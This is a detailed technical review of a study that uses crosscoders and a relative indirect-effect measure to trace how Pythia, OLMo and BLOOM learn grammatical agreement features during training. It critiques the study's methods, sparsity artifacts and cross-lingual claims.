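### How much each feature matters

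The crosscoder's weights already give a rough measure of how far a feature belongs to one checkpoint. Lindsey and colleagues compared the lengths of its decoder columns. For checkpoints c₁ and c₂, this relative decoder norm, or RelDec, is

RelDec_i = ‖W_dec,i^c₂‖ / (‖W_dec,i^c₁‖ + ‖W_dec,i^c₂‖).

A RelDec value near 0 means the feature belongs to c₁, a value near 1 means it belongs to c₂, and a value around 0.5 means they share it. RelDec covers every feature in the dictionary, including the thousands with no bearing on grammar, but Bayazit and colleagues wanted to know which features help a checkpoint predict the right verb.

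They measure this with the indirect effect, which is how much ablating one feature changes the model's preference for the correct answer. The preference is

m = log p(wrong) − log p(correct),

so a lower m is better. The indirect effect is m after setting the feature to zero, minus m before. Suppose a model gives "have" a probability of 8% after "The octopi" and "has" 2%. Then m = log(0.02/0.08) = −1.39. If zeroing a plural-noun feature brings both to 5%, m rises to 0 and the indirect effect is 1.39. A positive effect means that the feature was helping, and a negative one means that it was getting in the way.

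Doing this separately for 16,384 features, three checkpoints and 3,577 sentences could take 176 million runs of the model. The team instead estimated all the effects together with integrated gradients. A gradient measures how quickly m changes as a feature's activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the whole activation would give a quick estimate of the effect of removing the feature, but a poor one if m doesn't change at a steady rate along the way. Integrated gradients average the gradient over several points between zero and the feature's actual activation:

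IE_i ≈ −f_i × (1/N) Σ_α ∂m/∂f_i, taken at αf_i for α = 0, 1/N, …, (N−1)/N.

The team used N = 10. Marks and colleagues had found that a single gradient was accurate for most autoencoder features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients did much better.

Much of this part of the method comes from Mueller's earlier work. Mueller was last author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and Samuel Marks was first author. *Sparse Feature Circuits* applied the ten-step estimate to features and tested it on subject–verb agreement. In a case study, it kept only components with an effect above 0.1. Mueller was also first author of the 2020 paper that introduced CLAMS. The new measure in the 2025 paper is the Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE).

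### From effects to shares

RelIE is each checkpoint's share of a feature's total indirect effect, ignoring sign:

RelIE_i^c = |IE_i^c| / Σ_k |IE_i^k|, where k runs over all the checkpoints compared.

Suppose a hypothetical feature has effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 at three successive checkpoints, so it matters a little at first and most at the end. The effects total 2.0, which gives RelIE values of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60.

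A feature with effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 has the same RelIE, although it matters half as much throughout. So does one with effects of −0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, which at first harmed the model's choice of verb and later helped it. RelIE doesn't show that change. A share can also fall while the effect stays the same. If the last effect in the original example were 2.4, the middle checkpoint's share would drop from 0.30 to 0.19, even though its effect would still be 0.6. Interpreting RelIE therefore requires the raw effects, which the team also plots for the features with the most positive and most negative values.

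The team sets average effects below 0.1 to zero, presumably going by absolute value, since they also report negative effects. This can make a weak feature look absent. For example, if a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.11, their shares of the total should be 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38. The cut-off changes these shares to 0, 0 and 1, so a feature that all three checkpoints use about equally appears to belong only to the last.

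It isn't clear how often this happened, because the published shares don't fit the cut-off very well. One Pythia feature has shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. If 0.1 was the smallest effect kept, the feature's effect at the final checkpoint must have been at least 6.5, enough to change the odds between the two verb forms more than 600-fold, which seems like a lot for one feature. The team may have used the cut-off only to decide which features to include, in which case it wouldn't have distorted the shares.

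Finally, the authors took the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint and labelled them by hand, using the pretraining text that activated each feature most. They described the pattern and rated how consistent and complex it was, using questions adapted from Marks and colleagues. They didn't see the RelIE values while labelling. Someone who saw them and expected early features to be simple might have described them that way. For languages that none of them spoke natively, they used translators and checked the labels with at least one native speaker.

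### Checking RelIE against direct ablation

To test RelIE, the team took the ten features with the largest estimated effects on each of four BLiMP tasks and ablated them one at a time. For each feature, they divided the change in m at the later checkpoint by the change at the earlier one, ignoring sign. They then calculated the rank correlation of this ratio with RelIE and with RelDec, where a correlation of 1 means exactly the same order.

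| Checkpoints compared | RelDec | RelIE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, 128M and 1B | 0.710 | 0.957 |
| Pythia, 1B and 4B | 0.870 | 0.937 |
| Pythia, 4B and 286B | 0.781 | 0.942 |
| OLMo, 2B and 4B | 0.925 | 0.971 |
| OLMo, 4B and 33B | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| OLMo, 33B and 3T | 0.797 | 0.932 |

RelIE did better than RelDec in every comparison except OLMo's 4B and 33B checkpoints. For Pythia, RelIE averages 0.945 overall and RelDec averages 0.787. For OLMo, Bayazit and colleagues report overall averages of 0.952 and 0.843, but the individual results in their table average 0.939 and 0.888, which reduces RelIE's lead by about half.

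The high correlations mainly show that integrated gradients, which the rest of the analysis depends on, are a good substitute for ablation here. With perfect estimates of the indirect effects, RelIE would rank the features exactly as ablation does, because both compare the same two quantities. But the team selected the features by estimated indirect effect, so the test doesn't show whether the method missed important features by underestimating their effects. It also can't show whether the crosscoder divided the activations into the right features.

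### What the crosscoder leaves out

A crosscoder never rebuilds activations perfectly. To see how much it loses, the team replaced the model's own middle-layer activations with the rebuilt ones and measured the increase in cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. These are the results for the three-checkpoint crosscoders, averaged over three random seeds:

| Checkpoints | Features active per token | Increase at first | Increase at second | Increase at last |
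| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia: 1B, 4B, 286B | 215 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| OLMo: 4B, 33B, 3T | 225 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| BLOOM: 6B, 55B, 341B | 118 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Bayazit and colleagues describe the increases as mostly below 0.2, and around 0.35 when the checkpoints are far apart. The largest are considerably higher, such as 0.54 at Pythia's final checkpoint, which means its perplexity is 72% higher when it runs on the rebuilt activations. The team notes that early checkpoints have less performance to lose because they already predict text poorly. Even so, the crosscoder misses the most at Pythia's and OLMo's final checkpoints, where one would look for features that take a long time to learn.

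Reconstruction quality was repeatable across the three seeds, but this doesn't show that the same features come back each time. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the autoencoder features most likely to reappear with a new seed also carry most of the information that matters for prediction. If crosscoders behave similarly, the features with the largest effects should be among the more reliable ones.

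### Shared features that look exclusive

A more serious problem comes from the L1 penalty. When Lindsey and colleagues compared a model before and after fine-tuning, they found three distinct groups of features: those only in the original, those only in the fine-tuned version, and those in both. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that an L1 crosscoder can put a feature in one of the exclusive groups when both models actually have it, and they described two ways this happens.

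In "complete shrinkage", both models represent a concept but one represents it more weakly. The penalty for keeping the weaker decoder column can outweigh the small improvement in reconstruction, so training shrinks the column to zero. The concept is still in that model's activations, but the crosscoder's reconstruction omits it.

In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder reconstructs the same concept with different features in each model. In the simplest case, it learns two duplicate features, one for each model. A shared feature with activation f and decoder columns d_A and d_B has a penalty of f(‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖). Two exclusive features that activate on the same tokens have the same total penalty, f‖d_A‖ + f‖d_B‖, so the penalty does not favor the single shared feature.

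Minder and colleagues tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature that seemed exclusive to the chat model, they ignored its base decoder and calculated how well the feature, rescaled to fit, could help explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 supposedly exclusive features in the L1 crosscoder failed the test. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features in each batch of text instead of penalizing decoder length, and most of that crosscoder's exclusive features passed.

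Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoders use the L1 penalty. Their batch size, learning rate, dictionary size and penalty strength also match those in Kissane and colleagues' *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024). Kissane and colleagues chose these values as defaults without systematic tuning, and Minder and colleagues found similar artifacts in the resulting crosscoder. Bayazit and colleagues thank Minder for advice on training crosscoders but don't list such artifacts among their limitations.

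RelIE doesn't remove the problem, even though its formula has no decoder lengths in it. A feature can affect checkpoint c only through its decoder column there:

∂m/∂f_i = (∂m/∂x̂_c) · W_dec,i^c.

If training has shrunk that column to zero, the indirect effect and the checkpoint's RelIE are also zero. Direct ablation also gives zero, because removing a feature that contributes nothing has no effect. The validation test therefore couldn't have detected the artifact.

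The OLMo results contain a possible example. The authors labelled two features as detectors of regular plural nouns, one with a RelIE of 1.00 at 4 billion tokens and the other with a RelIE of 1.00 at 33 billion. OLMo may have replaced one representation with another, or the two features may respond to different plural nouns, since the labels are brief. But one would also expect this result if the crosscoder had split a single lasting feature in two. Minder and colleagues' rescaling test could help to decide between these explanations.

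The penalty may also make exclusive features harder to label. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model activate about ten times as often as shared ones and often respond to unrelated things. They suggest this happens because dictionary space is limited and a shared feature improves the reconstruction of two models, so an exclusive one has to respond to more things to be as useful. This may partly explain why five of the six leading features specific to BLOOM's final checkpoint have no label.

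Switching to BatchTopK might make the autoencoders less consistent across random seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders using TopK, a closely related method, were less consistent than those with an L1 penalty.

These artifacts make features look more exclusive than they are, so they affect some of the study's results more than others. When RelIE is well above zero at several checkpoints, the feature has a working decoder column at each of them, which is fairly good evidence that it persisted. A RelIE near 1.00 at a single checkpoint is much weaker evidence that the model gained or lost a concept.

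## What the checkpoint study found about how models learn grammar

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that a model learning English first relies on detectors for particular words and word endings, and later on detectors for grammatical categories. In a multilingual model, they find that features for single languages give way to features shared by several languages. Their tables support the English result fairly well up to 4 billion training tokens and less well after that. The multilingual result is weaker because much of the late sharing involves features that nobody could interpret.

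### From word endings to kinds of noun

Whether Pythia-1B should predict "have" or "has" depends on whether the subject is plural. Word endings are a simple clue. The ending "-ists", as in "capitalists" and "pharmacists", almost always marks a plural noun, so a feature that responds to it already helps the model predict the right verb.

The team found an "-ists" detector in three separate crosscoders. Between the checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, 91% of its effect was at the later one. Between those at 1 billion and 4 billion, only 37% was. Each crosscoder learns its own dictionary, so finding the detector three times is good evidence that Pythia really has one.

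The three-checkpoint crosscoder shows what happened next. These are the RelIE values, meaning each checkpoint's share of a feature's total effect on the choice of verb:

| What the feature detects | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
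| Regular plural nouns | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Plural nouns in technical text | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The detector of plural nouns for people responds to "people", "students" and "bloggers", which have no ending in common, so by 4 billion tokens Pythia was using something closer to a category than a word ending. The detector of nouns formed from verbs, which has most of its effect at 286 billion tokens, responds to words like "reactions" and "performance". The team doesn't explain how this detector helps with agreement, but it could help the model recognise "performance" as the subject in "its performance degrades".

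One of several exceptions is a detector of regular plural nouns for groups of people, which belongs entirely to the *1-billion* checkpoint when only the 1-billion-token and 4-billion-token checkpoints are compared. In the three-checkpoint crosscoder, only 2% of the corresponding detector's effect comes from that checkpoint. Perhaps both checkpoints can recognise such nouns and the crosscoders split one ability into several features, an artifact that Minder and colleagues found in crosscoders with the same L1 penalty. Or the features may respond to different nouns. Either way, Pythia seems to have recognised some plural nouns for people earlier than the summary suggests.

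The features for "man" and "woman" don't fit the progression from word detectors to grammatical ones either. They mattered at 1 billion tokens, much less at 4 billion, and then substantially again at 286 billion.

The table for the three-checkpoint crosscoder lists 24 features, and the team classes nine of them as specific to the checkpoint at 286 billion tokens. Two of the nine detect newlines, three detect names, and one has no label. The other three are clearly grammatical and detect prepositions, nouns formed from verbs, and plural nouns in technical text. Preposition and name detectors also appear as late features when the team compares only the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. The detector of nouns formed from verbs doesn't, so the evidence for it comes from only one crosscoder.

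The late plural detectors are also narrower than some of the earlier ones. In the comparison of 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, the feature with the broadest label, which covers regular and irregular plurals, has about 80% of its effect at the earlier checkpoint. One of the late features detects plural nouns for objects in HTML and computer code. "From specific to abstract" reasonably describes the change up to 4 billion tokens, but after that Pythia seems to specialise as much as it generalises.

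### Why features change when accuracy doesn't

Pythia's accuracy passes 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stays roughly level, while the leading features continue to change. Accuracy measures only whether the correct verb is more probable than the wrong one. If "have" is correct, a model scores the same whether it makes "have" 1.5 times or 30 times as probable as the wrong verb. The indirect effect is based on how much more probable the correct verb is, so it can reveal changes that accuracy misses.

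The model could also reach the same answer in a different way. Because it is trained to predict all kinds of text, a feature may develop for another purpose and affect agreement as a side effect. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities, but it shows why a flat test score is poor evidence that learning has stopped.

No single feature seems to have a large effect. In the team's plot of Pythia's most positive and most negative features, the effects reach only about 0.2 in size. Removing a feature with an effect that large changes the odds between the two verb forms by about a fifth, so agreement probably depends on many features together. Effects this small also make it unlikely that the team applied its cut-off of 0.1 before calculating the shares. The tables of labelled features give shares without signs, so they don't show which late features help with agreement and which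 hinder it.

It's also unclear how much of the change is real. When Bayazit and colleagues plotted up to 100 features, they found that the most important ones were mainly shared by the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, with other clusters specific to each checkpoint. Only one of the 24 features in the table belongs to the shared group, and it has no label. The L1 penalty could have exaggerated the change by making lasting features look temporary.

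OLMo-1B took more tokens than Pythia. Its detector of plural nouns for people's jobs or attributes has no measurable effect at 4 billion tokens, but has the same effect at 33 billion as at 3 trillion. However, 33 billion tokens is about 1% of OLMo's training, and 4 billion is about 1% of Pythia's. The similar percentages may be a coincidence, since there are so few checkpoints and the models were trained on different data.

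OLMo also has a detector of nouns formed from verbs, but all of its effect is at 4 billion tokens, the earliest checkpoint in that comparison. In Pythia it was one of the late features. So particular detectors don't appear in the same order in both models, even if both tend to move away from simple word detectors. The team also points out that surface features remain important for longer in OLMo. Three of the seven features that the team classes as specific to 3 trillion tokens detect newlines.

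### Features shared between languages

BLOOM-1B learned from text in many languages, so it could have one detector for a concept such as relative pronouns or a separate one for each language. In a September 2025 Bluesky thread, Bayazit wrote that after 6 billion tokens of training, most detectors are language-specific or respond to punctuation, and that detectors shared across languages emerge by 341 billion.

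The team's labels suggest that much of the change happened earlier. In the comparison of the checkpoints at 550 million and 6 billion tokens, five of the six features specific to the earlier one respond to a single language. One of these detects the French word "et". Of the eight features specific to the later checkpoint, three have no label and the other five respond to at least four languages each. One of those five detects "who" and "that" and their equivalents in five languages.

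According to the team, the features BLOOM shared across languages at 6 billion tokens were mostly limited to punctuation. The three-checkpoint crosscoder contains an even clearer exception, a feature with 83% of its effect at that stage that detects plural nouns in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish.

Bayazit and colleagues write that the language-specific features merge into shared ones. The crosscoder shows that some features lose importance and others gain it, but it doesn't really show merging. In at least one case, a language-specific feature and a shared one coexist. A detector of the English word "that" keeps 24% of its effect at 341 billion tokens, while a detector of relative pronouns in five languages matters about equally at all three checkpoints.

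The team measured sharing more systematically using agreement in number, person and gender. For each language and type of agreement, they ranked BLOOM's features by indirect effect at one checkpoint and took the top ten. They then counted how many of these each pair of languages shared. Two random sets of ten from a dictionary of 16,384 would share 0.006 features on average, so even one or two shared features is far above chance. But the count leaves out a feature that ranks tenth in one language and eleventh in another.

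English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped moderately at 6 billion tokens, slightly less at 55 billion, and much more at 341 billion. BLOOM did about equally well on the task at the last two checkpoints, so better accuracy doesn't explain the rise. The team suggests that a shared alphabet and similar, fairly predictable agreement rules made sharing easier.

In the tables for English and French, ten English features and nine French ones have most of their effect at 341 billion tokens, and all nine French features are also on the English list. Of the nine features in this late overlap, two detect punctuation or brackets and the other seven have no label. BLOOM may well be using the same features for both languages, but the tables give little evidence that these features represent shared *grammar*.

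Some of this overlap may come from features that activate on almost any text, which could reach the top ten for several languages without representing anything the languages have in common. Most of the overlapping features have RelIE values close to 1.00 at the final checkpoint, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that such exclusive features tend to activate often and on unrelated things. Similar features may also explain the dip at 55 billion tokens, since four of the five French features specific to that checkpoint have no label and don't appear on the English list.

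The evidence for shared grammar is much better for features that have sizeable effects at several checkpoints, such as the relative-pronoun detector. Another such feature responds to verbs and adjectives followed by a particle or preposition, like "accustomed to", in four languages. These features show that BLOOM shares some grammar between languages, but not that it shares much more at the end of training than at 6 billion tokens.

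### Why Hindi and Arabic share less

Hindi and Arabic have little overlap with the other languages even at 341 billion tokens. This may be because they have richer agreement systems. A Hindi verb can agree with either its subject or its object, depending on its aspect (roughly, whether it presents the action as ongoing or complete), so a feature that only helps to find a plural subject would be less useful in Hindi.

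BLOOM's leading Hindi features fit this explanation. They include markers of habitual and completed action, masculine and feminine possessives, and forms of "to be". Of the 18 features in the Hindi table, 16 respond only to Hindi. The other two, both unlabeled, are also on the English and French lists.

The second explanation is that BLOOM saw too little Hindi and Arabic, a possibility Deniz Bayazit raised in the Bluesky thread. Hindi makes up about 2% of the training mix and Arabic 5%, compared with 35% for English and 15% for French. In the comparison of 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, Arabic shared more features with other languages than Hindi did, as one would expect if the amount of data mattered.

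But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because Portuguese makes up only 6% of the mix, barely more than Arabic, yet overlaps heavily with English, French and Spanish. Portuguese shares an alphabet with these languages and closely resembles Spanish, so it can benefit from what BLOOM learns from them. Arabic has no such relative among the six languages tested. Alphabet, similarity to other languages, grammar and amount of data all vary together here, and six languages are too few to separate their effects.

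Scarce data could also have affected the crosscoder. The team trained it on 400 million tokens with the same mix of languages, so about 140 million were English and 8 million were Hindi. It may have been less able to find Hindi features, or to detect when Hindi shares a feature with another language. A better test would be to train several models and their crosscoders on equal amounts of each language, and then vary the amount of Hindi.

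### Comparison with other studies of training

Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study a similar question in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*. They found that models first learned two languages separately and linked them later. This agrees with the general order that Bayazit's team proposes for BLOOM, but it doesn't confirm any particular timing.

For English, the closest comparison is with a paper by Ge and colleagues, who say they are the first, to their knowledge, to use crosscoders to study training dynamics. Bayazit's team writes that earlier work had used crosscoders only to study changes after pretraining. Both papers came out in September 2025, so both claims are understandable.

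Ge and colleagues followed Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were present when the weights were still random, then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form at about 2 billion tokens of training. Before that, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which token tends to follow which. The "-ists" detector fits this early stage well, because learning that plural verbs often follow "-ists" is almost the same as learning which token follows which.

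Ge's team also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 to 5. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.309, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing. Bayazit's team rated complexity by hand, but their paper doesn't compare the ratings across checkpoints. The result from Ge's team suggests that models do move from simple to complex features, but only modestly and with many exceptions like those in Bayazit's tables.

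The two studies partly agree on subject–verb agreement. Ge's team used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the model has to ignore "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark phrases like "near the desk" and where they end. Three of these later features were each the most influential at different times, which supports the idea that a model keeps changing how it handles agreement.

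But Ge and colleagues also found that most features, once formed, lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints, whereas many features in Bayazit's tables belong almost entirely to one checkpoint. Ge's figure covers all the features that emerged during training, while Bayazit's tables cover only those with the largest effects on agreement. Ge's team also used a different sparsity penalty and many more checkpoints. Running their crosscoder on Bayazit's agreement task would show how much of the turnover in Bayazit's features comes from the method.

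In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a model's activations are enough to preserve its predictions. They broke the activations at each checkpoint into candidate directions, learned a mask that kept as few directions as possible, and ran the model using only those. Their seven models included three Pythia models and the version of OLMo-1B that Bayazit's team used.

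Rebuilding the activations took a median of 73.0% of the candidate directions (counting partly kept ones as fractions), while preserving the model's predictions took only 6.6%, with a loss of 0.8 percentage points in accuracy. Most of the variation in the activations therefore seems to matter little for the next token. This is a good reason to rank features by their effect on predictions, as RelIE does. It also means a crosscoder, which learns to rebuild activations, may devote much of its dictionary to information the model hardly uses.

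Despite their paper's title, Bernas and colleagues don't estimate when any concept first becomes sufficient, and they don't follow individual concepts from one checkpoint to the next. Their study therefore can't confirm or correct the points in training at which Bayazit's team found particular features.

### Limitations and ethics

Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints influences their results, that features from very early checkpoints are harder to interpret, and that benchmarks such as BLiMP cover only part of the variety of real language. They suggest that later work should follow whole circuits (groups of connected components) across layers. The team examined only one layer of BLOOM, so the model may share more Hindi grammar in other layers.

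They also say that labelling is partly subjective, and their tables contain an example that bears directly on the main claim. In one table they describe the "-ists" feature as a detector of part of a word, which makes it a simple token detector. In another they describe it as a detector of plural nouns ending in "-ists", which makes it sound partly grammatical. Someone who preferred the second description throughout would see a smaller change between 1 billion and 4 billion tokens.

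Features identified by integrated gradients may not cause the model's choice, though direct ablations reduce this worry for the features the team tested. The team also warns against treating features as stable or humanlike concepts just because they have neat labels. A model may also use concepts that people have no words for, so some of BLOOM's unlabelled features could be meaningful.

In their ethics statement, the team suggests that studying how languages share features could help explain why a model works worse in some languages than others. They add that detailed maps of a model's internal representations could help safety researchers but also help people design more sophisticated attacks.
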